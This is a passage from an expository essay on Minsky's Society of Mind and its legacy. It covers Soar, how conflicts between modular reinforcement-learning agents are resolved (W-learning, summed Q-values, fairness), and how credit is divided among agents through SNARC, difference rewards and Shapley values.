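Singh says the society of mind directly inspired two later programs. One is an action-selection network that Pattie Maes described in 1989. Each module in the network stands for one action, such as picking up a sander, and lists the conditions the action requires and the conditions it changes. A module that cannot yet run passes activation to modules that could bring about its missing conditions. A module can act once its conditions hold and its activation is high enough. In one test, a simulated robot had to sand a board and spray-paint itself, and it had to sand first because painting itself would put it out of operation. The network found a workable order without producing an explicit plan. It uses Minsky's idea of simple agents that switch one another on, but not his theory of memory or development.

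The other program is Erik Mueller's ThoughtTreasure, which worked on understanding children's stories. It combined facts with procedures and used several representations, including floor plans for questions about where things are. This mix is close to Minsky's claim about diversity, but the program's components were conventional programs, not agencies assembled from tiny agents. Singh also says that Jaime Carbonell's derivational analogy, a method of replaying old decisions, came directly from the K-line theory.

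In a 2002 proposal, Robert Hearn described his earlier simulated creature as, to his knowledge, the first attempt to implement many of the ideas in Minsky's *The Society of Mind* literally. The creature lived in a flat world of walls, boxes, coloured blocks and moving food. It sorted blocks into boxes of the same colour, chased food when hungry and registered pain when it hit a wall. Its controller had about 350 units, many of which stood for larger groups of simpler ones.

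The creature could see the details of only one object at a time, so it needed memory for almost everything. To find food, one unit loaded the description "small, round, green" into a short-term memory for the target. The eye then moved from place to place until what it saw matched that memory. Other units turned the body towards the eye and moved it forward. Three more memories held the landmarks to the left, to the right and ahead. When the creature turned left, the landmark that had been ahead moved into the memory for "right". Together, these memories let the creature recognise where it was and carry a red block around a wall to a red box it could not see.

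Hearn wrote the map of locations into the network himself, and the creature formed no permanent memories. He also left out level-bands, Minsky's account of how a K-line attaches most firmly at one level of detail. Hearn considered them among the most powerful and least well specified parts of the theory. He defended the lack of learning with the case of H. M., a patient who could not form new long-term memories but was otherwise quite normal. Hearn concluded that researchers should first work out which structures intelligent behaviour needs and then ask how a system could learn them. But H. M. had spent years learning before he lost the ability, so his case shows only that a person can use old knowledge without acquiring more, not that a programmer could supply that knowledge by hand.

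Minsky helped plan the most ambitious design, described in *Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004). It would have perhaps millions of agents, each about the size of a rule or a subroutine. Different sets of agents would produce different "ways to think", and special agents would switch to another way when one began to fail. The architecture had six layers, from instinctive reactions to thinking about oneself in relation to others, and divided knowledge into realms such as the spatial, the physical and the social.

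Switching would be slow if each new set of agents had to start from nothing. The design therefore links representations as paranomes do, which the paper calls a "panalogy", short for parallel analogy. Suppose a robot is planning a route that passes close to Robbie, a talkative robot. The path planner records only that the two will be near each other. A panalogy copies this fact to a social agency, where a rule predicts a delay, and the robot looks for another path. Copying the fact immediately, rather than after the planner has finished, keeps the robot from wasting time on a bad route.

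The planned test was a simulated world in which two robots, Blue and Pink, build a tower. Blue cannot reach a block and asks Pink for help. Singh and colleagues list 31 steps in Blue's reasoning. In one, Blue replaces the goal of a tower "three" blocks high with one "several" blocks high. In another, it considers whether Pink might want the block for itself. They wrote this list to illustrate the design, and no running program produced it. The implementation was still under development, many of the agents that detect failures existed only as English sentences, and the paper does not discuss learning in detail. The paper explains much more fully than the book how the parts might fit together, but it gives no evidence that they would work.

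### The dispute with Soar

Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described in 1987, is the main attempt to do the opposite. It treats every task as a search through a problem space, which consists of possible states and the operators that turn one state into another. It stores long-term knowledge as rules that specify what to do when certain conditions hold. Murdock and Davies (2000), in *SOAR*, summarise the 1987 paper as claiming that this one framework can support a broad range of reasoning.

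Suppose a robot controlled by Soar could move either a red block or a blue one, and no rule favours either. This is an impasse, so Soar automatically creates a subgoal of choosing between them, which it might pursue by simulating each move. If the simulation shows that the red block has to go first, Soar returns to the original task and stores a new rule that links the relevant conditions to that choice, a process called chunking. The next time those conditions occur, the rule applies immediately, without an impasse.

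Minsky reviewed Newell's book about Soar in 1993 and, according to Singh, noticed striking similarities to his own theory. Chunking resembles forming a K-line because both save the result of solving a problem. Soar's handling of impasses resembles the work of Minsky's managers, which bring in new agents when the active ones conflict. But a chunk is a rule in the same format as all Soar's other rules, while a K-line only switches agents back on. Soar also uses one procedure for every impasse, whereas Minsky expected many kinds of manager.

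The remaining disagreement is about what to look for in a theory of mind. Newell wanted the smallest set of mechanisms that could support the widest range of thought. A small set has a scientific advantage because each mechanism has to work on many tasks, and a failure on any of them counts against it. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, instead wanted to work out how to organise many different schemes so that they could use one another's abilities. Singh concedes that someone could build a society of agents on top of Soar, just as one computer can run many different programs, but complains that Soar's developers typically did not because they were interested in the common base.

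Soar had the clear advantage that people could run it, but this did not settle whether it was a good theory of the mind. *Problem spaces, language and connectionism* (1992), a commentary on Newell's book, objected that "too many of the details are missing", which is also the usual complaint about Minsky. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), a review, concluded that Soar was "ill specified" as a psychological theory and did not hold up well under empirical testing. By 2008, Laird had extended the architecture with separate memories for facts and past episodes, reinforcement learning, and mental imagery. These additions brought Soar somewhat closer to Minsky's position, although its rules and impasses remained central.

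### The 1991 reviews and Minsky's reply

The April 1991 issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* carried four reviews of *The Society of Mind*, by Michael Dyer, Matthew Ginsberg, George Reeke and Stephen Smoliar, according to the bibliography dblp. The reviews fill 49 pages, and Minsky's reply takes up another 26.

Dyer's review offered alternatives to Minsky's way of building frames from simple units. Given the sentence "Mary gives Jack the kite", a network can activate its units for Mary, Jack, kite and giving all at once, but this does not indicate who gave the kite to whom. Minsky's solution was the pronome, which has a short-term memory for a single role. One alternative in the review was Lokendra Shastri's SHRUTI, which links a role to whatever fills it by having their units fire at the same moments.

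Singh uses Minsky's reply to explain how agencies might exchange complicated ideas. The sending agency rebuilds the idea step by step, for instance by retrieving a frame for giving and then filling in the giver. Each step also produces a signal, and the receiving agency responds by carrying out a corresponding step with its own representations. The two agencies don't need to store the idea in the same form, but they have to agree well enough on what each signal means. This requirement brings back part of the shared language Minsky had hoped to avoid, although only for the larger agencies.

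Minsky had answered the broader complaint about missing detail as early as 1977, in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*. He predicted that some AI researchers would "cry out for more lower-level details", and replied that the overall organisation of the mind raised real questions of its own and that details would miss the point if machines that used them could not be made to think. This was a fair defence of an early sketch, but it became weaker over time, because a programmer has to fill in the details to find out whether an organisation works. Hearn, who admired the theory, found it hard to know precisely what its terms meant until someone proposed mechanisms that others could build and test.

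Missing detail also makes the theory hard to test. If a program based on K-lines fails, the fault may lie in the theory or in what the programmer had to invent to complete it. Hearn, for example, largely designed his program's short-term memories himself, so their success or failure would be only weak evidence about Minsky's theory.

Singh lists four kinds of learning from Minsky's book: storing each experience separately, finding one description that covers several examples, linking two descriptions by analogy, and redescribing what one already knows. The objection that the theory barely covers learning is still partly right, because none of the four comes with a procedure as definite as the update rule of Q-learning, which a programmer can implement directly.

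### Why multi-agent research turned to self-interested agents

The contract net depends on honest bids. Honesty is a safe assumption when one team has programmed every station, as was usual in early multi-agent research. In 1985 Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth argued that designers should not assume such goodwill, because agents that act for different people may have different goals.

Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin later used the example of delivery agents that can exchange letters before setting out. Both can save time if each takes the letters for one part of town. But an agent may do better by hiding a letter, if this gets it a shorter round on which it can still deliver the hidden letter. The designer has to find bargaining rules under which agents don't gain by lying. Game theory already had precise methods for such problems. There, a rational agent is one that chooses the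 action with the greatest expected benefit by its own preferences. This definition applies however the agent works inside, so it suited the commercial internet of the 1990s, where programs from different owners had to trade and make appointments without access to one another's code.

The same definition leaves out most of what Minsky wanted to explain. It starts with an agent that already has preferences and can choose sensibly between actions. Minsky asked how parts with no such abilities could produce them. A theory of bargaining can take goals as given, but Minsky also wanted to know where they come from. He suggested that children acquire many of their goals through praise and blame from the people they are attached to.

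Singh judged that by 2003 multi-agent research had made progress on communication, coordination and joint planning, but much less on the kind of system Minsky described, which would use many representations, start with some common sense, develop in stages and rearrange itself to think in different ways. He thought the theory was ahead of its time, because few researchers in the 1980s and 1990s could work across learning, language, perception and action, and the field had split into dozens of specialities. As Minsky's collaborator, he had some reason to blame the field more than the theory. A graduate student could prove a theorem about auctions or improve a planner in a few years, but *The Society of Mind* offered few problems of that size with a clear test of success.

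Self-interest also has no obvious place inside Minsky's society. The agent See cannot gain anything by deceiving the agent Grasp, because neither has interests of its own. But if an engineer gives the modules of one robot separate rewards, an action that earns a reward for one module may prevent another from earning its own.

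## How conflicts between agents are settled

In the book's section *Conflict*, Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker, which knocks down the towers that a child's Builder agent puts up. If there is nothing to smash, Wrecker can put Builder to work. The two conflict when the tower is tall enough for Wrecker to knock down but Builder would still make it taller. The simplest policy would leave the decision to Wrecker, which started the job, but Minsky thinks a real child's mind is more complicated. Builder and Wrecker may both work for a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. These three work for Play, which competes in turn with Eat and Sleep.

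### The principle of non-compromise

Minsky assumes that conflicts tend to move upward. While Builder and Wrecker disagree, Play-with-Blocks grows weaker and less able to suppress Play-with-Dolls. If the conflict lasts, Play grows weaker too, and Eat or Sleep may take control. Minsky calls this the principle of non-compromise. According to MIT's *Glossary of Terms*, which copies its definitions from the book, other agents then "dismiss" those that could not settle their conflict.

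This rule needs only a strength that falls while a conflict lasts. No agent has to work out whether Builder or Wrecker is right, so the rule could work for agents too simple to interpret one another's reasons. The drawback is that the child may abandon the blocks when either building or smashing would have been better.

In Singh's account of the principle, by contrast, a manager treats the disagreement as a sign that the problem needs restating and brings in a third agent with another perspective. Ideally, this removes the conflict, and the manager never has to choose a side.

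Minsky (1988) also provides a basis for this version in *Papert's Principle*, which describes a group of agents that compare quantities. One of them, Appearance, reports "more" when the agent Tall is active and "less" when the agent Thin is active. If someone pours water from a wide jar into a narrow one, the water becomes both taller and thinner, so Appearance reports nothing. Another agency can then settle the question, for example by using the fact that nobody added water. Minsky does not explain in general how a manager finds the right agency to ask, which is the hardest part to program.

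Both versions reject averaging. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar, and one agent proposes steering 30 degrees left while another proposes 30 degrees right. Either plan avoids the pillar, but their average steers the robot straight into it. With the jars, the average of "more" and "less" is "the same", which happens to be correct. But the average would still be "the same" if someone had spilled half the water while pouring.

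Averaging works well when everything between two agents' proposals is also acceptable. If two agents estimate the distance to a block, the average of their estimates is often more accurate than either one. The principle of non-compromise is therefore a better guide to choosing between plans than to combining measurements.

### Picking one winner

Reinforcement learning makes such conflicts measurable. Each module of a robot may learn its own Q-values, but the controller has to choose a single action at every step.

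One method is to let a single module win. *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995) proposed a way for modules to compete for control, drawing on Brooks's layered robots and Watkins's Q-learning. *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) cited *The Society of Mind* for the use of the word "agent" for several learners inside one body. *The general form of a Society of Mind based on Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of Humphrys's doctoral thesis, later sketched how the method might extend to large numbers of agents. Some of his modules were almost as simple as Minsky's agents. The one that looked for the charging plug sensed only the plug's direction and stored just 90 Q-values.

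In W-learning, each module i proposes the action aᵢ that has its highest Q-value in the current state s. It also has a weight for that state, Wᵢ(s), and the controller carries out the proposal with the highest weight. Every losing module then calculates how much it lost by not being in control:

loss = Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − [ rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) ]

new Wᵢ(s) = Wᵢ(s) + α [ loss − Wᵢ(s) ]

Here rᵢ is the reward the module received after the winner's action, and s′ is the state that action led to. For example, a module expects 5 from its own proposal, but the winner's action brings it no reward and leads to a state where its best Q-value is 4. With γ = 0.9, its loss is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. If its weight was 1 and α = 0.5, its new weight is 1.2. If the winner's weight was 1.1 and no other module has a weight above 1.2, this module will win the next time the original state occurs.

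The winning module's weight stays the same. A module in control has an expected loss of zero, so updating would lower its weight until another module took over, and the competition would never end.

Humphrys calls this rule "minimize the worst unhappiness", because control goes to the module that would otherwise lose the most. A simpler rule gives control to the module with the highest Q-value. He compared the two rules in a small example:

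| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values of module A | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Q-values of module B | 0 | 0.9 |

Under the simpler rule, A wins with 1.1 and B gets nothing. Under W-learning, B wins because it would lose 0.9 by giving way, while A would lose only 0.1. The two modules together then get 1.9.

Humphrys tested several methods on a simulated house robot. It had to pick up dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its plug. These scores from 1996 are now of historical interest:

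| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One Q-learner for all the goals | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with strict priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning, with weights based on part of the state | 13.4 |
| Controller that learns which module to obey | 13.6 |
| W-learning, with weights based on the full state | 14.9 |
| Module with the highest Q-value wins | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

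In negotiated W-learning, all the modules have the same set of actions, so each can look up its own Q-value for the action a rival proposes and calculate its loss immediately instead of learning it from experience.

The results are good evidence that dividing up this task helped, but weaker evidence for the rule about losses. Humphrys used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find good reward sizes for the competing modules, whereas the single learner had one fixed reward function. The simpler rule also came second, ahead of both ordinary forms of W-learning. Humphrys suggested this was because situations like his two-action example hardly ever arose in the house. Most actions were movements, so if one module lost little by changing direction, the two directions were usually similar and the other module had little to gain.

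A later test on a real program was inconclusive. Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic (2024), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimisation in Autonomous Systems*, used a neural-network version of W-learning to choose among 42 configurations of a web server. One module was rewarded for fast responses and the other for low cost. They compared it with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, which received the sum of the two rewards. W-learning had a slightly lower average response time (0.236 against 0.248) but a higher cost (0.168 against 0.139), and both differences were within the range of uncertainty. W-learning's results also varied much more, because control kept switching between the modules.

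The idea is still in use. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) have modules bid for control and charge them for their bids. They name W-learning among the closest earlier methods.

### Adding up the values

The other main approach uses every module's rating of every action. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), each module sends the controller its Q-values for all actions. The controller adds up the Q-values for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. Unlike a controller that receives only one recommendation from each module, it can find an action that is not the best for any module but is good for several.

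van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to video games. They split a game's reward into parts, trained a separate set of Q-values on each, and added the results. Their first test was a 10 × 10 grid with fruit in five of ten possible places. With one module per place, the system clearly outperformed a DQN that used an identical network. Each module had an easier problem to learn, since the value of one fruit depends mainly on how far away it is, while the value of the whole grid depends on where all the fruit is.

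Their larger test was the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with a module for each pellet, fruit and ghost. The system scored 25,304 points from the usual start and 23,770 from random starts, compared with 15,693 and 15,375 for a human player and 6,673 and 2,251 for the best earlier learning programs. These were strong results for 2017, but the designers had separated the objects on the screen and specified which rewards belonged to which objects. Separating the objects was not enough by itself, since another learning method scored only 2,423 with the objects separated and 2,168 without.

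An early version of the Ms. Pac-Man system reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets remained, the large negative values from the ghosts outweighed the small positive values from the pellets, so the player avoided ghosts and failed to finish the level. Summing the values worked only after the designers rescaled the point-scoring values to lie between 0 and 1 and reduced the weight of the ghosts.

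Van Seijen and colleagues do not cite Minsky, and neither does the team that later analysed their method. The method resembles his society in that it divides a task among specialised parts. But adding up the parts' preferences is rather different from Minsky's principle of non-compromise, because the sum can favour an action that none of the parts proposed.

### A robot that never moves

Adding Q-values can lead to very poor decisions if each module calculates them as though it will control the next step. Suppose a robot stands between two goals, one step to the left and one step to the right, and each goal has its own module. Reaching either goal gives that goal's module a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The robot can also stay where it is, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each module values moving to its own goal at 1 and moving to the other at 0. It values staying at 0.9, because it expects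 to move the robot to its own goal on the next step. The totals are 1 for moving left, 1 for moving right and 1.8 for staying, so a robot that always picks the highest total never reaches either goal.

For the left-goal module, moving left is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0. Staying is worth 0.9, on the assumption that the robot will move left on the next step. The right-goal module makes the opposite assumption:

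| | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-goal module | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right-goal module | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

The controller chooses to stay. The values don't change, so it keeps choosing to stay, and the robot never earns anything. The robot can't achieve the total of 1.8 because it would have to go both left and right.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call such a state an attractor. For goals worth r₁ and r₂, staying appears to be worth γ(r₁ + r₂), and the robot is stuck whenever this is more than the larger reward. This can happen even when one goal is clearly better. If the goals are worth 3 and 1 and γ is 0.9, staying appears to be worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which is more than the 3 for going to the better goal. The problem therefore differs from that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot choose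 between two equally good options. Breaking ties at random wouldn't help the robot, because its options aren't tied.

Picking a winner avoids the trap because neither module proposes staying. In W-learning, a module that loses control here loses a reward of 1, so both weights rise towards 1 over repeated episodes. Sometimes the left-goal module will win and sometimes the right-goal one, but the robot receives a reward of 1 every time. Minsky's weakening rule would also end the deadlock, though with less reward. The manager of the two modules would lose strength with every wasted step until a rival, such as recharging, took control.

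It is also possible to keep the sum and correct the values. Each module has to value an action according to what the controller will actually do next. The learning method Sarsa does this by replacing the highest Q-value in the next state with the Q-value of the action the controller really takes there:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose the modules start with the mistaken values in the table and α = 1. The robot stays, receives no reward and is about to stay again, so each module's value for staying falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The sum of the two values falls from 1.8 to 1.62, and after six updates it is 0.96. This is less than the total of 1 for moving, so the robot moves, say, left. From then on, staying for one step means going left a step later, which is worth 0.9 to the left-goal module and 0 to the other. The total of 0.9 is less than the 1 for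 moving immediately, so the robot no longer stays.

Russell and Zimdars had already shown in 2003 that the sum leads to the best overall policy if the modules use Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning. Laroche and colleagues proved a similar result for modules that predict the controller's next action. Their guarantee requires every module to observe the full state, because a module that observes only one fruit cannot reliably predict where the controller will go next. This requirement removes much of the advantage of having small modules.

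"Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning" tested different assumptions that modules can make about who will choose future actions. The tests used Pac-Boy, a small maze game with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts. When each module assumed it would be in control and the discount factor was 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and waited there until a ghost came close. When the modules predicted the controller's choices instead, the player performed almost perfectly, even though each module saw only its own fruit.

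A discount factor of 0.4 also solved the problem, as it does in the two-goal example, where staying would be worth only 0.8. But a fruit ten steps away is then worth about 0.0001, so a little noise in the rewards was enough to keep the modules from detecting distant fruit.

Van Seijen and colleagues had used another remedy in Ms. Pac-Man, calculating each value as if all later moves would be random. In the two-goal example, this gives staying a value of about 0.43 for each module, or 0.86 in total, so the robot moves. But the method makes the agent too cautious, because a corridor beside a ghost is rated as very dangerous when later moves are assumed to be random. In Pac-Boy, an agent using this method rarely collected all the fruit.

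### When the compromise is best

In other situations, picking a winner gives the worse result. Suppose a security robot has to choose one place to stand for the night. One module earns 1 if the robot stands at the north door, and the other earns 1 if it stands at the south door. From the middle of the corridor the robot can see both doors fairly well, so each module earns 0.8:

| | North door | Middle | South door |
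|---|---|---|---|
| North-door module | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| South-door module | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |

The table is almost the same as the one for the two goals, but here the robot can actually earn the total of 1.6, because both modules receive their 0.8. Adding the values leads the robot to the middle. W-learning sends it to one of the doors, where it earns 1, because neither module proposes the middle.

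The fault lies more in the procedure than in the aim of minimising the worst unhappiness. In the middle each module loses only 0.2, while at either door one of them loses 1, so a controller that compared losses for every action would choose the middle. Humphrys, in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, recognised that W-learning only approximates this kind of global decision. Alternatively, under Singh's reading of non-compromise, a third agent that represents the task as watching the corridor rather than guarding a particular door could propose the middle.

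In 1996, Humphrys described adding the modules' Q-values but did not test the method. He expected it to cause dithering, in which the robot pursues no goal to the end. The Pac-Boy player that waited in the middle of the maze did something similar. Humphrys also thought a large majority of modules could outweigh one that faced a permanent loss. For example, 20 modules that each gain 0.1 from picking up dirt outweigh a battery module that loses 1, even if a flat battery means the robot will never pick up dirt again. If the dirt modules could observe the battery, their own Q-values would include this future loss, so the danger comes from adding the Q-values of modules that each observe only part of the situation.

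### Whose rewards count for more

Both approaches depend on the sizes of the modules' rewards. Multiplying one module's rewards by ten doesn't change its policy when it acts alone, but its Q-values and losses become ten times as large, so it wins more conflicts. Humphrys used this effect to tune his modules, but it causes problems when different people write the modules.

Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with a simulated rabbit that had one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, a system that added the modules' Q-values scored noticeably lower, but their alternative, Arbi-Q, was unaffected. In Arbi-Q, a separate learner chooses which module controls the rabbit in each state, and is rewarded for the rabbit's overall success. This design is much like the controller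 that scored 13.6 in Humphrys's house. Someone has to write the overall reward, and because the controller can only choose between the actions that the modules rank highest, it would also miss the middle of the corridor.

No voting rule can avoid every such problem. Simpkins and Isbell describe a 2006 result by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, based on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections. A fair rule should work for any set of modules and choose an action if they all prefer it. Its choice between two actions should not depend on whether a third is available or on the scale of any one module's Q-values. No single module should always get its way. With three or more possible actions, no rule can meet all these conditions. Arbi-Q gives up the last condition by treating its controller as a benevolent dictator.

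Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have recently studied what a system should maximise. Their work addresses a problem that Minsky also addressed, but it does not develop his theory. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *FairDICE* that a weighted sum of rewards cannot express some ideas of fairness, such as making the worst-off objective as well off as possible.

Suppose the security robot's corridor is dark, so that standing in the middle earns each module only 0.4. The middle is still the best of the three places for whichever module does worse, because at either door one module earns 1 and the other earns nothing. But no weighted sum of the modules' rewards will select the middle. If the weights add up to 1, at least one module has a weight of 0.5 or more, so that module's door scores at least 0.5, while the middle scores 0.4. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement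 Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that directly maximise the reward of the worst-off group, even when there are very many groups.

Taking turns can be fairer still. If the robot tosses a coin each night to choose a door, each module earns 0.5 on average, more than the 0.4 each would get from the dark corridor. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) shows more generally that policies that include chance, or change over time, can be fairer than fixed ones. On any night the robot still follows one module's plan completely, as it would under W-learning, and the compromise is only in how often each module wins.

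## How credit is divided among agents

In the house robot and the Ms. Pac-Man player, each module had its own reward. That is possible only if a designer knows in advance how to divide the system's success. Often the parts share one result, such as a finished tower or a lost game, and the system has to work out which parts to change. Minsky ran into this problem with a machine he built 35 years before *The Society of Mind*.

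### SNARC's reward button

In 1951 Minsky and Dean Edmonds, a physics student, built SNARC, the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Computer, which had forty electronic units wired together at random. Minsky explained how it worked in *Show and tell*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2011. A knob on each unit set the probability that an incoming signal would get through. A signal that got through charged a capacitor, which then leaked for a few seconds, so the remaining charge depended on how recently the unit had fired.

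When the simulated rat did something the experimenters liked, they pressed a button. A motor then pulled a chain that ran to all forty knobs, but magnetic clutches engaged only the knobs on units whose capacitors still held charge. Those knobs turned a little, and the ones on the most recently active units turned furthest. The capacitors served as short-term memory and the knobs as long-term memory. Many reinforcement learning programs now keep a similar fading record of recent choices, called an eligibility trace.

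SNARC learned to solve easy mazes but never hard problems. Minsky explains why in the section *Reinforcement and Reward*, where he calls the forty units agents. In a complicated maze, the same agent might suggest a good direction at one moment and a bad one at another. If the rat reached the goal anyway, the reward made both suggestions more likely, and their effects tended to cancel out.

Suppose one agent makes the rat turn left whenever it meets a wall. Turning left is correct at one junction but leads to a dead end at the next. The agent has only one adjustable parameter, and no value of it is right at both junctions. A Q-learner avoids this by storing a separate value for turning left at each junction, provided it can tell the junctions apart. But Minsky thought any machine of limited size would have to reuse its agents in different contexts, as when two tasks need the agent See at once.

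Changing how far back the reward reached would not have solved the problem. A machine that strengthens only what it did in the last few moments before a success can learn only solutions a few steps long, but one that reaches further back also strengthens its bad moves and may erase other things it had learned. In *Learning machine theories after SNARC*, Minsky recalled that his doctoral thesis turned to machines that would predict what might happen and compare the predictions before responding.

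### A million decisions and one result

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) named the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of dividing credit for a success among the decisions that led to it. If winning a game of chess involves a million internal decisions, a program could give each of them a millionth of the credit. Minsky argued that this works only when the decisions are sufficiently independent, and that machines whose decisions are this independent are weak problem solvers.

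Minsky's example of failure was a program by Richard Friedberg that was designed to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and adjusted its preference for each instruction according to whether the whole program had worked. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than chance would have. An instruction is rarely good or bad by itself, so Minsky thought the credit should go to groups of instructions that perform some function together.

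Minsky agreed with Allen Newell that a game has to supply much more information than whether it was won or lost. Newell proposed measuring success goal by goal. When a program achieves a goal, it strengthens the subgoals that led there, and when it fails, it weakens them. Minsky also recommended training a machine on a graded series of problems, so that each new problem needs only simple combinations of methods the machine already has.

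In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto attribute the credit-assignment problem to Minsky's paper and describe all their methods as, in a sense, attempts to solve it.

Credit is harder to assign in a society of agents because no agent has the information needed to assign it well. In the section *Learning and Memory*, Minsky writes that high-level agents have almost no information about which low-level processes exist, and low-level agents have almost none about the existence of higher goals. For example, the agencies that move a person's legs do the same work whether the person is walking home or to the office.

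### Alice, Bill and Charles

In *Local Responsibility*, Minsky explains two ways of assigning credit through a story about a wholesale store. Alice, the owner, asks her manager, Bill, to increase sales. Bill tells the salesman, Charles, to sell more radios, and Charles gets a large order on good terms. But radios are in short supply, and the firm cannot deliver them. Alice has reason to punish Bill, who should have checked the inventory. It is less clear whether Charles deserves a reward.

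Under local reward, Bill rewards Charles for following his order, whether or not the order helped the firm. Charles gets nothing under global reward, because his work did not contribute to Alice's goal.

Local reward is easy to build because each decision involves only an agent and its supervisor. Global reward needs machinery to trace an unbroken chain of completed subgoals from each agent up to the original goal. Minsky expected global reward to slow learning, because agents would often learn nothing from an experience. With local reward, many agents can improve their skills at the same time, even when the larger project fails. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton later used local reward in a reinforcement learning system under the name "reward hiding".

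Minsky argued that global reward makes agents more responsible. Charles could eventually learn to check the inventory himself, and could no longer excuse a bad action by saying he had followed orders. This caution is worth the delay when mistakes are very dangerous or the system has plenty of time. Minsky suspected that the mind has several such schemes, and that other agents learn which to use in which circumstances.

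The story is easier to apply to people than to Minsky's agents. An agent like Grasp cannot inspect anything outside its own job, so global reward could only teach it to act more or less often. Minsky also saw that credit has to depend on the subproblem. Pushing a block aside may help a child build a tower, but a child who concluded that pushing is generally useful would be unable to build another one.

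By 2005, in a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky put more weight on judging the choices behind a success. A chess player gains little by recording the moves of a winning game, because the same positions are unlikely to recur. It helps more to credit the strategy and the choices that led to it. He also suggested mental experiments that vary parts of what happened. Carol, a child who has learned to fill a cup by carrying liquid with a spoon, may have frowned while doing it, and she has to avoid concluding that frowning helped.

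### What would have happened otherwise

Multi-agent reinforcement learning has turned this kind of experiment into arithmetic. The formulas address Minsky's problem, but they do not come from his book.

Let G be the result for the whole store. It is 10 if Charles gets an order and Bill has secured the stock, −5 if Charles gets an order without stock, and 0 if there is no order. In Minsky's story, G is −5. The simplest scheme, a *shared team reward*, gives every agent G, so Charles and Bill each get −5.

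A *difference reward* compares the result with what would have happened if one agent had done something else:

Dᵢ = G(all) − G(with i's action replaced by a default)

If Charles's default is to take no order, the alternative result is 0, and his reward is −5 − 0 = −5. If Bill's default is to secure the stock, the alternative result is 10, and his reward is −5 − 10 = −15. Bill gets three times as much blame as Charles, which fits Alice's view.

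The blame depends on the default, however. Suppose Bill's default is to do nothing. He did nothing in the story, so the alternative is the same as what happened, and his reward is 0:

| Bill's default | Reward if he does nothing | Reward if he secures the stock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock secured | −15 | 0 | 15 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Bill looks badly at fault with one default and blameless with the other. For a single decision like this, though, the default doesn't change what he should learn. Securing the stock is worth 15 more in both cases, so a learner that compares the two actions will come to prefer securing it.

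Difference rewards are safe for the same reason. The subtracted term does not depend on what Charles actually did, so he can raise his own reward only by raising G. Difference rewards are also less noisy than a shared reward. Suppose a firm has 100 salespeople, each of whom brings in either 10 or nothing on a given day, with equal probability. The total from the other 99 typically varies by about 50, which hides the effect of one order by Charles. A difference reward removes this noise by subtracting the other salespeople's contribution.

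David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and colleagues at NASA developed these rewards around 2000. In one test, each agent chose a night to visit a bar that was enjoyable only if it was neither empty nor crowded. Agents with these rewards learned to spread themselves over the week much better than agents rewarded with the whole group's total enjoyment. However, to calculate such a reward, the designer has to know what G would have been in a situation that never occurred.

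Difference rewards also do not always add up to the actual result. In the store example, they total −20, although the firm lost only 5. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this by adding the agents' actions one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each one makes.

The baseline is no order and stock secured, where G is 0. If Charles's order comes first, it raises G to 10, and Bill's failure then lowers it to −5. If Bill's failure comes first, G stays at 0, and Charles's order then lowers it to −5. Charles's average contribution is (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5 and Bill's is (−15 + 0)/2 = −7.5, which sum to −5. Charles now earns a small reward for the order, much as he would under Minsky's local scheme.

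*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the properties that make this division attractive. Agents that contribute equally get equal credit, an irrelevant agent gets none, and the credits add up to the total. But the division takes a lot of calculation, because the number of possible groups doubles with each extra agent, from 16 for four agents (counting the empty group) to 512 for nine.

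### When a shared goal stops everyone learning

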